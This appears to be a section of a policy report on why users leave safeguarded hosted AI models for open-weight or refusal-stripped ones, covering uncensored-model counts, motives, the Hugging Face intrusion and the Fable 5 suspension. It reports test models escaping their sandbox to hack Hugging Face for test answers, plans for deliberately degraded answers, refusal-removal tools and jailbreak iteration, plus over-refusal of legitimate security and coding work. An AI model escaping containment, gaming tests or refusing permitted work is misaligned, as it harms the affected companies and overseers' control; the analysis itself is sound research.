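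A notice matters even more when a classifier causes the refusal, because the user might otherwise blame the model or her own wording. Anthropic says on its help page that it intends fallbacks from Fable 5 and 5.1 to be visible. If users could appeal a block, the provider would also get examples of its mistakes, but it would have to keep the conversations. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to find false positives, and some privacy-minded users who might have stayed with hosted models will object to that.

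Notifying users of blocks also helps attackers, who can see exactly when a jailbreak attempt fails, change one thing, and try again. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker learns about each block, can return to an earlier point in the conversation, and gets 400 calls to the model. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5. A provider could reduce the risk by telling users which subject triggered the block without identifying the words that did it. It would also need to limit appeals, or attackers could use them to work out what gets blocked.

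#### What the remedies are worth to a user

The earlier model of the choice gives a rough idea of how much these remedies could matter. The user still has 20% of her tasks blocked, a completed task is worth 10, and other friction costs 0.5. The only thing that changes is what she gets from a blocked task, and again all the numbers are invented:

| What happens to a blocked task | Worth of that task | Average value per task |
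|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | −4 | 6.70 |
| Refusal with a useful reason | −2 | 7.10 |
| Partial answer | 5 | 8.50 |
| Answer from a weaker model | 8 | 9.10 |

The uncensored model was worth 7.00 to the user, and verified access was worth 8.08. On these numbers, even a better refusal would be barely enough to keep her from switching to the uncensored model, with no improvement in the classifier's accuracy. A partial answer or a weaker model would help her more than verification would, without any paperwork.

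The result depends on 80% of her work being answered in full. For a toxicologist whose every request goes to the weaker model, the hosted service is worth only 7.50. If open-weight models improved until a completed task was worth 9.1, as in the earlier example, the uncensored model would be worth 8.10 to her and she would switch. Sending requests to a weaker model therefore keeps specialists on the hosted service only while that model is at least about as good as the ones they could download. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page still says that many cybersecurity and biology queries go to less capable models, and it refers teams to the company's verification programs if their legitimate work suffers.

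## Who uses uncensored models and why

Thousands of uncensored models are available to anyone, and people download them millions of times a month. It is much harder to find out how many people download them, or how many would have stayed with a hosted model that refused less.

### How many models there are

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. The lab identified 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of which other people had compressed to run on ordinary computers. Of the copies, 52% came from three accounts. The copies are on separate accounts and sites, so deleting an original does little to make the model unavailable.

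Other counts differ a lot. *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026), a report by the security software vendor ThreatDown, found 6,644 models in July 2026.

| Source | Data up to | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | March 2025 | Models without effective safeguards, altered or not | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Repositories that matched a list of keywords | 8,608 |
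| *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | March 2026 | Altered originals and their repackaged copies | 11,635 |
| ThreatDown | July 2026 | Models under five labels, such as "uncensored" | 6,644 |

Most of the disagreement between sources comes from how they define "uncensored". The most downloaded model in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* is Mistral-7B-v0.1, with about 20 million downloads. It is an ordinary model that its developer released without moderation, so nobody had to remove any safeguards. Sokhansanj's keywords in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* included "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed", and some models that match those words may refuse requests as often as any other model. ThreatDown relied on publishers' labels for their own models.

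The labels usually reflect a real difference in behavior. In Sokhansanj's tests, described earlier, altered and unaltered models differed most on requests for harmful instructions, such as designing a phishing scam. The unaltered models complied with almost none of these, and the altered ones with more than 75%. But compliance varied considerably among the altered models, and one unaltered model complied with 39% of the prompts. Larger models were no more compliant than smaller ones.

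The number of models is growing fast. ThreatDown counted 75 new ones in July 2025, 822 in April 2026 and 611 in June. If its monthly chart covers the same models as its total, about two thirds of the models in that total were less than a year old.

Much of this growth probably happened because the models became easier to make. Before November 2025, someone who wanted to remove a model's refusals had to understand its internals. A free tool called Heretic then reduced the job to a single command, and 10a Labs found that the number of original uncensored models published each month rose from about 89 to about 338. A hobbyist can use Heretic to publish a dozen models in a weekend, even if nobody else ever runs them, so the number of models could rise sharply without more people using them.

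### Why downloads don't count people

ThreatDown also reports 22 million downloads in 30 days, about half of the 43.1 million all-time downloads that Sokhansanj counted up to September 2025. The two studies counted different sets of models, so these figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate. Sokhansanj's total was only a little higher than the 38.4 million downloads of one popular ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

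Hugging Face publishes download counts for each repository but not for each user. Someone who tries five models adds five downloads, and a rented server may download the same model again each time it starts afresh. The actual mix of servers and hobbyists is unknown, but all 22 million downloads could come from about 730,000 servers that each download a model once a day, or from 2.2 million hobbyists who each tried ten models.

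The count can also be too low, because one copy of a model can serve thousands of people through a website. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service described in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, had more than 14,000 active users and offered them two versions of Hartford's Dolphin under other names. Most of those users presumably never visited Hugging Face. People can also get models elsewhere, such as through Ollama, a program that downloads a model from its own library and runs it with one command.

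Compressed models made up 47.5% of the repositories in Sokhansanj's data but only 10.1% of the downloads. People who run a model at home usually want a compressed version, so many of the downloads may come from developers, rented servers and people who make compressed copies. But Sokhansanj had to infer compression from names and tags, and treated models without such tags as uncompressed, so the real gap may be smaller.

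### What people build with the models

Applications are slightly better evidence of use than downloads, because someone wrote each one for a purpose. Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and another 16% processed documents. Only 92, or about 6%, were specifically for sexual role-play or storytelling. Few of the applications seem to have much of an audience. They averaged about seven stars each, which GitHub users give to projects to bookmark them.

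10a Labs classed a quarter of these applications as explicitly malicious, but that figure is uncertain. It classed all the others as ambiguous and had no category for harmless ones. A language model sorted the applications in a single pass, and nobody compared its classifications with human judgments, so its error rate is unknown. If it wrongly classed one in ten truly ambiguous applications as malicious and made no other mistakes, the true malicious share would be about 17%.

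An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, reached a much lower figure. Two security professionals spent seven days reading GitHub projects by hand and found 229 that used models on their list. They judged most of them benign and only 14, or 6%, malicious. They classed all 14 as sexual role-play or storytelling, including one that imitated Hitler. They didn't class any as a hacking tool.

The malicious share depends heavily on how researchers search and what they count as "malicious", and the two studies differed in both. 10a Labs searched for model names and for 37 terms describing kinds of application, and those terms may have turned up more hacking tools. The earlier list of models included ordinary ones such as Mistral-7B, whose users may have had no interest in avoiding refusals.

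It is unclear why document-processing tools use uncensored models, since summarising invoices shouldn't provoke many refusals. 10a Labs treats the lack of safeguards in all these applications as a deliberate choice, which may be right for tools that handle crime reports or medical records. But 30% of the applications use Dolphin models, a share that 10a Labs attributes mainly to Dolphin's place in Ollama's library. Some developers may have picked Dolphin because it was easy to install, without caring whether it refused. If so, refusals didn't drive these developers away from hosted models, and reducing refusals wouldn't persuade them to switch.

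### Whether easier installation brings more use

If convenience matters to users of uncensored models too, safe hosted access has to compete with free software that is itself getting easier to use. 10a Labs has some evidence that convenience does matter to them. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, before Heretic increased the supply of models in November. 10a Labs concludes that applications followed ease of installation more than the supply of models, because the acceleration coincided with Ollama becoming a mature product. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% tell users to download a model directly from Hugging Face.

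This is plausible, but the argument from timing is weak. Ollama matured gradually, and other things changed in 2025. AI coding tools, for example, made all kinds of software quicker to write. A better test would compare these applications with ones built on ordinary open-weight models. If both kinds grew at the same rate, the cause was probably something that affected all local AI. That could still be Ollama, but it could just as easily be better models or cheaper hardware. The data also end in early March 2026, so developers had only about four months to build anything with the models that Heretic made possible.

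The busiest account that repackages models, mradermacher, takes public requests for models to convert, and its request page had about 3,000 discussions. This is some further evidence that many people want a model they can run straight away and would rather ask somebody else to prepare it. Not all of them wanted an uncensored model, since about a fifth of the account's output is ordinary models.

Easier installation would change the result of the earlier worked example, which uses invented numbers. Setting up the uncensored model involved 50 units of friction, and a user with 50 tasks left preferred to apply for verified access, which was worth 7.08 per task to her. If a one-command installer cut the setup friction to 10 units, the uncensored model would be worth 7.30 per task and she would download it instead. As installation gets easier, a verified access program that was convenient enough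 last year may no longer be.

### What draws people to their own models

The best study of motives covers people who run open-weight models of all kinds. For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected 52,518 posts from r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own machines. The posts dated from March 10, 2023 to January 30, 2025. They used software to group the posts by topic, then read the most discussed posts on relevant topics. The paper gives two different sizes for the sample they read, 134 posts with 2,270 comments and 124 posts with 14,813 comments. Of the 134 posts, 55 came from topics about openness and reasons for adopting open models.

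Members repeatedly mentioned control. One complained that unannounced updates to a hosted model had broken their workflow. Another used a model in therapy and had to keep patients' information private. Others liked being able to experiment without paying for each attempt. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens (the small pieces of text models read and write) at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest hosted service.

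Members also called the safeguards on hosted models paternalistic, and one compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". They used uncensored models for purposes including horror stories and erotic role-play, which some defended as a safer alternative to ordinary pornography. These users mainly want a model that seldom refuses, whereas a therapist who needs privacy may be satisfied with an ordinary open-weight model.

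Difficult setup and weaker models put people off. Members described a steep learning curve, with instructions scattered across many GitHub projects, and one called the process a "usability nightmare". Some found that open models handled languages other than English badly. Hosted models could also be cheaper. One member calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at its limit for six years before it cost less than buying the same work from OpenAI. This needn't conflict with the earlier estimate, which leaves out the price of the hardware.

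Lee and colleagues didn't measure how common each motive was, so their study doesn't show which ones matter most often. One researcher did all the coding, although the team discussed it regularly. The sample consists of popular posts on a forum for enthusiasts. People who gave up on installing a model would have little reason to stay there, so the study may understate how much setup puts people off. The study also ended before Heretic and the strongest open models of 2026 came out, so setup and quality are probably smaller obstacles today than forum members described.

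Quality remains an obstacle for uncensored models in particular. Removing refusals can noticeably degrade performance, especially in the largest models, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*. Sokhansanj saw little sign of this, finding that only 2.6% of the altered models' answers were nonsense and 0.6% were errors. But that test counted only broken answers, not those that were merely worse than the original model's.

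Uncensored models are also limited by their size. In Sokhansanj's data, the most common one had about 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a mid-range graphics card but far smaller than the best open-weight models. A model that size can write a passable story or hold a conversation, but a security researcher would often find it too weak. People who choose one over a much better hosted model must value something else highly, such as privacy, price or the lack of refusals, though we can't tell which from the choice alone.

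### Role-play and fiction

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) uses records of what people did with their models, which the other researchers lacked. The records came from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of hosted and open-weight models. In the second half of 2025, role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed there, and programming for 15% to 20%. Programming requests are typically several times longer than others, so role-play's lead would be even larger in a count of requests.

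These figures come from an automated classifier applied to the first 1,000 characters of about one prompt in 400. The sample covered only users who had agreed to this analysis in exchange for a discount, and people with embarrassing prompts may have been less willing to agree. "Role-play" was a broad category that included adult content, games and ordinary creative dialogue, and the study gives no figure for how much of it was sexual.

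This also doesn't show what people do with uncensored models, because Sokhansanj found almost none on OpenRouter. Most of these role-players were therefore using models whose developers had left the refusals in, and apparently found them permissive enough. Closed-weight models still handled 42% of all role-play on OpenRouter by late 2025, down from about 70% in May. An interest in role-play is thus a poor guide to whether someone needs an uncensored model. Those who do need one probably want stories that ordinary open-weight models also refuse to write.

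What the makers of uncensored models say about them fits this picture better. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* sorted the models on its list by the purposes given in their tags and descriptions. A model could have several purposes:

| Declared purpose | Models | Share of the 11,598 |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 44% |
| Sexual or other "not safe for work" role-play | 3,446 | 30% |
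| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| "Not safe for work" storytelling | 2,369 | 20% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3% |

Fiction and sex are far more common purposes here than security or medicine. However, the study counts available models rather than how much they are used, and about three quarters of them are compressed copies, so a popular role-play model with twenty copies counts twenty times. The study also classes all these purposes as malicious, including medical advice, so its totals for "malicious functionalities" shouldn't be read as counts of criminal models.

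### A survey of people who try to get round refusals

No survey of people who use uncensored models seems to exist. The closest one covers users of hosted chatbots. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), Grosse and Ebert screened a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024, then analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. About a quarter of these regular users had tried to get a chatbot to answer something it had refused. Weekly users made up 36% of the original sample, which suggests that very roughly 9% of UK adults had tried this.

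Many survey respondents said they tried to get past a chatbot's refusal out of curiosity, for fun or because they wanted the information. Few people would admit a criminal purpose to a survey company, and the researchers started with only two motives in mind, adding the testing of limits after volunteers suggested it. Still, wanting to get past a refusal seems quite ordinary among people who use chatbots often.

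Rephrasing a question for fun is very different from installing a model, and most of that quarter have probably never considered doing so. The survey is better evidence of how many people might one day switch than of how many already have. If installing an uncensored model becomes as easy as installing a phone app, more of them could try it out of the same curiosity. Fewer refusals on a hosted model would give them less to be curious about, but would not satisfy people who enjoy testing limits.

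### Which of these motives a provider could meet

A provider could win back people whose requests its own rules allow, such as defenders analysing malware, people with medical questions and novelists writing about violence, by refusing them less often. It can do this with better classifiers, partial answers or verified access. For people who want lawful erotica, the provider may have to change its rules. That change would probably reach more users than any improvement for professionals, judging by the uncensored models' declared purposes.

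Some of these people don't want to run a model themselves. Muah.AI's users went to a website, and 10a Labs describes Venice.ai, a company that sells access to uncensored models alongside mainstream ones such as Claude and Gemini, and that commissioned its own version of Dolphin. Venice.ai's customers have accepted that a company runs the model for them, so wanting to own the model can't explain their choice. They may be among the easiest users for another hosted service to win back, if it allowed what they want to write.

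A hosted model that answers every question doesn't help people who need privacy or ownership, such as a therapist who can't send out patients' records, or someone who wants to alter the weights or be sure that the model will behave the same way next year. An ordinary open-weight model would serve many of these people as well as an uncensored one, so the refusals trained into open-weight models may matter more to this group than anything a hosted provider does.

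Nobody should meet the demand for help with fraud, attacks on other people's computers or child sexual abuse material. Counts of applications and models can't show how many users want such help.

Users motivated by price or curiosity don't fit this division well. Someone processing billions of tokens at home to save $380 would return to a hosted model if it were cheaper, even if it refused just as often. A hobbyist who wants to see how a model behaves without refusals may lose interest within a week.

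No published study measures what share of users have each kind of motive. The two studies that sort models or applications by purpose can't easily fill the gap, because the largest category in each is general use, at 44% of the models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* and 37% of 10a Labs' applications. A novelist, a fraudster or someone who resents being lectured might use a general uncensored chatbot. Many users, like the analyst in the earlier example, will also have more than one motive.

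The data suggest that security professionals are a minority of users. Offensive cybersecurity is a declared purpose of only 4% of the models, and cybersecurity tools make up 16% of the applications, some of them malicious. The hypothetical group of a thousand users described earlier, which included 390 professionals, therefore probably overstated the case for verified access. These percentages measure supply and miss professionals who use a general model, but they would have to be far off for security work to be the main reason people use uncensored models. Verified access for defenders may still be worthwhile for the harm it prevents, but it is unlikely to reduce the use of uncensored models by much.

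Hugging Face or Ollama could learn more about who uses uncensored models and why by showing a short, anonymous questionnaire to people who download them. It would be most useful to ask whether a hosted model had refused them first and, if so, what they had asked it to do. Criminals would lie or skip the questionnaire, but most of the uncertainty is about lawful users, who have less reason to hide their motives.

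## What users did when access was tightened or loosened

People's stated motives don't show what they do when a hosted model refuses a request or becomes unavailable. Both happened to many users in 2026. Hugging Face published a detailed account of how it responded to a refusal, other security professionals described their responses more briefly, and one blogger collected traffic figures from the weeks when Anthropic had to withdraw a model.

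### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. It uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's processing machines, then stole credentials and moved through several server clusters over a weekend. The log of its actions contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face wanted to use AI agents to read the log, reconstruct the timeline, find out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

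The team first tried frontier models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code. So the team switched to running GLM-5.2 on its own machines. According to Hugging Face, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

The team moved from hosted models to GLM-5.2, an ordinary open-weight model, and so avoided the hosted services' safeguards. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* describes the team as running the model "without safety restrictions", which might suggest that somebody had removed its refusals, but Hugging Face names the developer's own release and mentions no alteration. The team would have done the same if uncensored models didn't exist.

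Hugging Face describes keeping the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in house as a second benefit. The order of events also suggests the refusals mattered more than privacy. The team was willing to send this material to hosted models, and the blocked requests had presumably already reached the providers. If the hosted models had answered, Hugging Face would probably have kept using them for the investigation. The company added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

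On July 21, five days after Hugging Face published its account, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruders were two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, with their refusals reduced and without the classifiers that protect its public service. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that connected the test environment to the outside, reached the internet, and searched Hugging Face's production database for the answers to the test. Hugging Face had wondered whether the attacker was using a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. It was neither, so we can learn little from the case about which models criminals use, though it is still good evidence of how safeguards can obstruct defenders.

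It's also unclear how much the refusals set the team back. Hugging Face doesn't say how long it spent on the hosted models before switching to GLM-5.2. When it compares hours with days, it is comparing AI with the usual way of doing such work, not GLM-5.2 with the models that refused. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem on the incident, writes for SANS, a security training organisation, that the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it couldn't tell leftover test code from real malware. A stronger model might have made some of that rebuilding unnecessary, or perhaps no model could have told the two apart.

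We also don't know which models refused. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) mentions a single unnamed American company, but Hugging Face refers to "providers" in the plural. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its verified access program only after the intrusion, so the team presumably hadn't tried OpenAI's models with looser safeguards.

Few organisations could have switched as quickly as Hugging Face, which employs AI engineers and owns suitable hardware. In the comments on its post, one reader asked whether a much smaller model would be good enough for an organisation without such hardware. Another replied that four Sparks, small desktop computers made by Nvidia, could run GLM-5.2. Even if that is right, a hospital would have to buy the computers and learn to use them before an attack.

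Lee recommends that kind of preparation. "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is," he writes. His advice could increase displacement in the long run, because an organisation that follows it does the setup work before any hosted model has refused it. When a refusal comes, switching takes almost no effort, and under the earlier model of the choice, that is when it is hardest to win a user back by improving hosted access.

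### Other defenders who met refusals

*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how Andrew Ng's team, like Hugging Face, finished defensive work this way after hosted coding agents wouldn't complete a security review of the team's own software. The team had fewer reasons to switch than Hugging Face did, because its code was already open source and so privacy can't have mattered much.

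InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026; Ukrainian for "AI increasingly refuses to help with cybersecurity questions") reports that some security teams switch to open models on their own machines after a hosted service refuses them, but doesn't give a number. Antipov (2026) made the same complaint a day earlier in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Russian for "If you want to test an exploit, first prove to the AI that you're not a villain"). The two articles open so similarly that they probably draw on the same interviews, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

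The clearest example in InternetUA's article is Crowdfense, a company that trades in software exploits and uses local models only partly because of refusals. Its chief technology officer, Paolo Stagno, said his colleagues use frontier hosted models mainly for reverse engineering, but search for vulnerabilities and write exploits on local systems so that the material never leaves the company's control. An unknown flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions, and a leak would let criminals use it before anyone had fixed it. Crowdfense would therefore have good reason to do this work locally even if hosted models never refused it. It still uses hosted models for its other work, so local models have only partly replaced them.

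Chris Thompson, the head of the security company RemoteThreat, thinks providers' policies are pushing law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open models, particularly the GLM family. He is well placed to hear what colleagues are doing, but this is his impression rather than a measurement.

InternetUA's article also explains why looser access may not be enough to keep these users. People in the industry complain that the same request from a verified account can get a full answer one day and a shortened safe version or a refusal on another. A team that can't predict which it will get has to keep a second model ready, whatever the average refusal rate. Shortened answers are also of limited use. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, says it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. An apparent vulnerability may turn out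 to be unreachable or to depend on a rare configuration.

Users who meet a refusal may not think verification is worth the trouble. A product engineer describes such a case in techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post from November. Claude Code found a security flaw in the engineer's own product, but the safeguards stopped it from making the one-line fix. The engineer objected to Anthropic's verification program because it meant waiting several business days, handing over an ID or passport, and losing any exemption from data retention, all without a guarantee of approval. The privacy-minded user in the worked example also found verification too burdensome, but one angry post can't show how common this reaction is.

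The defenders in these accounts describe moving to ordinary open-weight models, mostly GLM, rather than to the ones with refusals removed that the post says criminals can use. This fits the earlier point that the hospital analyst wouldn't need an uncensored model. It may also reflect who talks to reporters. A penetration tester has little reason to hide her use of GLM-5.2, but someone who left a hosted service to write explicit fiction is less likely to give an interview about it.

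### The reaction to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguards it knew would frustrate people. Three days later, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad.

Some blocked requests had no obvious connection to anything dangerous. Silicon Canals reported that, when asked what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes diseases such as BSE), Fable 5 passed the question to a weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had just joined Anthropic, admitted that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

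Programmers had similar trouble. it-daily's *False Positives* describes a case in which Fable 5 switched to an older model when asked to look for unused lines of source code. Those working in C, C++ and Rust seemed to be affected most, and words such as "unsafe" and "hook" could set off the safeguards. "Unsafe" is an ordinary keyword in Rust, so a classifier that reacts to it will interrupt a lot of harmless work.

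Another safeguard caused more anger because users couldn't see it. Anthropic had planned to make Fable 5 give subtly worse answers to people who seemed to be developing frontier language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called this "appalling", and that critics expected it to hinder academic research and make Anthropic's releases hard to trust. Anthropic soon told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

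A hidden safeguard would also make displacement harder to study. A user who gets a poor answer and isn't told that a safeguard caused it will probably blame the model. If she then moves to a competitor, she would tell a survey that she left because of quality, and the researcher wouldn't know that a safeguard was responsible.

These complaints don't show how many people left. Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter rose by roughly 30% in the week of Fable 5's launch. Many people were evidently willing to try a model whose safeguards annoyed them, at least for a few days. Those who complained may have kept using it for tasks the safeguards didn't block.

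### The weeks without Fable 5

The US government's order made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone from June 12 until July 1. What users did during that time may be better evidence than complaints, because everyone lost access at once, for a reason unrelated to what they wanted from the model.

The Fable 5 suspension is still a weak test of how users respond to tighter access. The model had been available for only three days, so few organisations had come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. The suspension also took a strong general model away from users who had never asked it about security, whereas a refusal would have blocked only particular requests.

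Much of the reaction was about what users might do. Security professionals, including some from Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom, wrote in an open letter that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" (The Independent, *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban*, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) describes developers and businesses around the world reassessing their dependence on American technology. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute pointed to a rally in Zhipu AI's shares. The rally shows what investors expected customers to do, which may be quite different from what customers did.

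*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal blog, used OpenRouter's records to compare AI developers' shares of weekly traffic through June. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6% in the last full week of the suspension, while the share of Zhipu AI's GLM models rose from nothing to 6.7%. The post concludes that most of the share Anthropic lost went to GLM.

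The post's own figures don't support this conclusion very well. Total traffic on OpenRouter grew from about 24 trillion to 32 trillion tokens a week over the month, so a developer could lose share without losing any business. Multiplying each share by the week's total gives a better picture. The figures below are approximate and in trillions of tokens in users' prompts:

| Developer | June 2–8, before launch | June 9–15, launch and shutdown | June 23–29, suspended |
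|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.6 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Xiaomi | 3.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| MiniMax | 2.9 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Tencent | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Google | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Zhipu AI (GLM) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

Anthropic handled more traffic at the end of June than before Fable 5 came out. It lost about 0.4 trillion tokens after the launch week, but the Chinese company MiniMax lost about 0.9 trillion even though nobody had suspended its models. OpenAI gained 0.6 trillion. The totals are therefore as consistent with people moving from Anthropic to OpenAI as with them moving to GLM.

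The GLM row uses daily figures from the same post because the weekly shares seem to count only the new model, GLM-5.2. Its predecessor, GLM-5.1, was already processing about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, so GLM's starting share was between 1% and 2% rather than zero.

The suspension could explain roughly a quarter to a half of GLM's growth, if GLM picked up all the tokens Anthropic lost. If Fable 5 had stayed and Anthropic had kept its 20.7% share, Anthropic would have handled about 6.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, 1.0 trillion more than it did. That shortfall is about half of the roughly 1.9 trillion tokens GLM gained. If Anthropic's share had instead settled back to the 19.1% it had before the launch, the shortfall would be about a quarter of GLM's gain. The shortfall could be larger than either estimate, because Fable 5 was available for only part of its launch week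 and might have gone on gaining users.

#### Suspension or new model

Zhipu AI launched GLM-5.2 a day after the shutdown, according to Shen, although OpenRouter recorded no traffic to it until June 16. The launch makes the effect of the suspension hard to measure, because a new and much better open-weight model would have attracted users anyway.

The daily figures suggest that the release of GLM-5.2 did more to increase GLM traffic than the suspension of Fable 5. Traffic to GLM-5.1 did not rise right after Fable 5 disappeared. The model processed 42 billion tokens on Saturday, June 13, 36 billion on Sunday and 50 billion on Monday, all below its average earlier in the month. GLM traffic jumped only on Tuesday, to 262 billion tokens, and then to 600 billion on Wednesday, when Zhipu AI released the weights of GLM-5.2. It later settled at around 330 billion a day. However, some users who missed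 Fable 5 may have been waiting for something good enough to replace it.

GLM-5.2 also cost a tenth as much as Fable 5, according to the blog. Tests by the companies Graphistry and Semgrep found it about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, Axios reported. A customer could have switched to it for price or quality without ever having had a request refused. Chinese models also gained market share in early 2025, when no American model had been suspended. Their share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, according to figures from the think tank RAND quoted in the blog.

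#### What OpenRouter can't show

Even if the suspension had caused all of GLM's growth, users would mostly have moved from one hosted service to another. A request to GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter goes to a company that runs the model and could monitor how it is used. OpenRouter's figures don't include people who downloaded GLM-5.2 to run themselves, as Hugging Face did, or uncensored models that no hosting company offers.

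Token counts also don't measure the number of users. The blog reports that GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens on a task, much like Claude Opus 4.8, while GPT-5.5 used only 16,000. If prompts differ in the same way, a developer who moved from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2 would add more than twice as much traffic to GLM as they removed from OpenAI, for the same work. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. OpenAI had less than 5% of the traffic there, presumably because most of its users go to it directly.

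Poe Zhao, an observer quoted in the blog, called what was happening "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning that developers were adding GLM-5.2 to the models they used and sending it some of their work. That would fit the traffic figures and what Stagno said about Crowdfense.

The blog gives only totals for each developer, which don't distinguish users who switched to GLM from new users who started with it. OpenRouter could learn much more by tracking the accounts in its own records that used Fable 5 between June 9 and June 12. If those accounts turned to GLM-5.2 more often than similar accounts that had never tried Fable 5, the difference would be a fair estimate of the suspension's effect. The study of NBC's departure from iTunes used essentially the same method, with the other networks as the comparison group.

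### When access came back

It is hard to tell from Fable 5's return whether restoring access brings users back, because Anthropic changed several things at once. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model came back with a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak behind the government's order in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. On most subscriptions, users could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after July 7 they would have to pay for it with separate credits. Users who stayed away in July may have been put off by the refusals, the price or the fear of another shutdown.

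The new classifier inconvenienced defenders without denying attackers much. Amazon researchers, whose report led to the order, had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Users and attackers who ran into the new block could therefore get the answer from almost any other model.

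The blog's figures stop on June 30, the day before Fable 5 returned, so they can't show whether GLM kept its new users. On July 12 the developer Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI was winning users "simply due to the uncertainty that surrounds Fable access". He gave no figures, and OpenAI had just suspended one of its usage limits, which could have attracted people by itself. If he was right, though, those users moved to another hosted service.

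By July 21, OpenAI had brought Hugging Face into its verified access program and was helping the company's teams use OpenAI's models to improve their defences. This is a rare case of a provider loosening its safeguards for a user known to have moved to an open-weight model. The circumstances were unusual, however. OpenAI had good reason to be generous because its own models had caused the intrusion, and Hugging Face didn't have to convince a provider that didn't know it that it was a legitimate defender.

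Soni and Singh quote Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, who thinks providers should respond to cases like this with "controlled capability allocation" rather than by removing their guardrails. OpenAI did roughly that for Hugging Face. But OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether Hugging Face moved any of its log analysis back to a hosted model. Hugging Face was already running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so it could accept OpenAI's offer and still keep GLM-5.2.

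## What verified access programs offer and what they ask in return

Unlike Hugging Face, most applicants to a verified access program have to persuade the provider that they are real defenders. OpenAI and Anthropic both run large programs for security work, and they changed their terms repeatedly during 2026. Applicants submit documents, accept stricter account security and give up some privacy, and in return the provider blocks less of their work. Large companies mostly benefit from this exchange, while people working alone get less and find it harder to qualify.

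### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started the program on February 5, 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity to have fewer requests blocked, and teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join a smaller, invitation-only group. Approved users still couldn't use the models to steal data, create malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for defenders.

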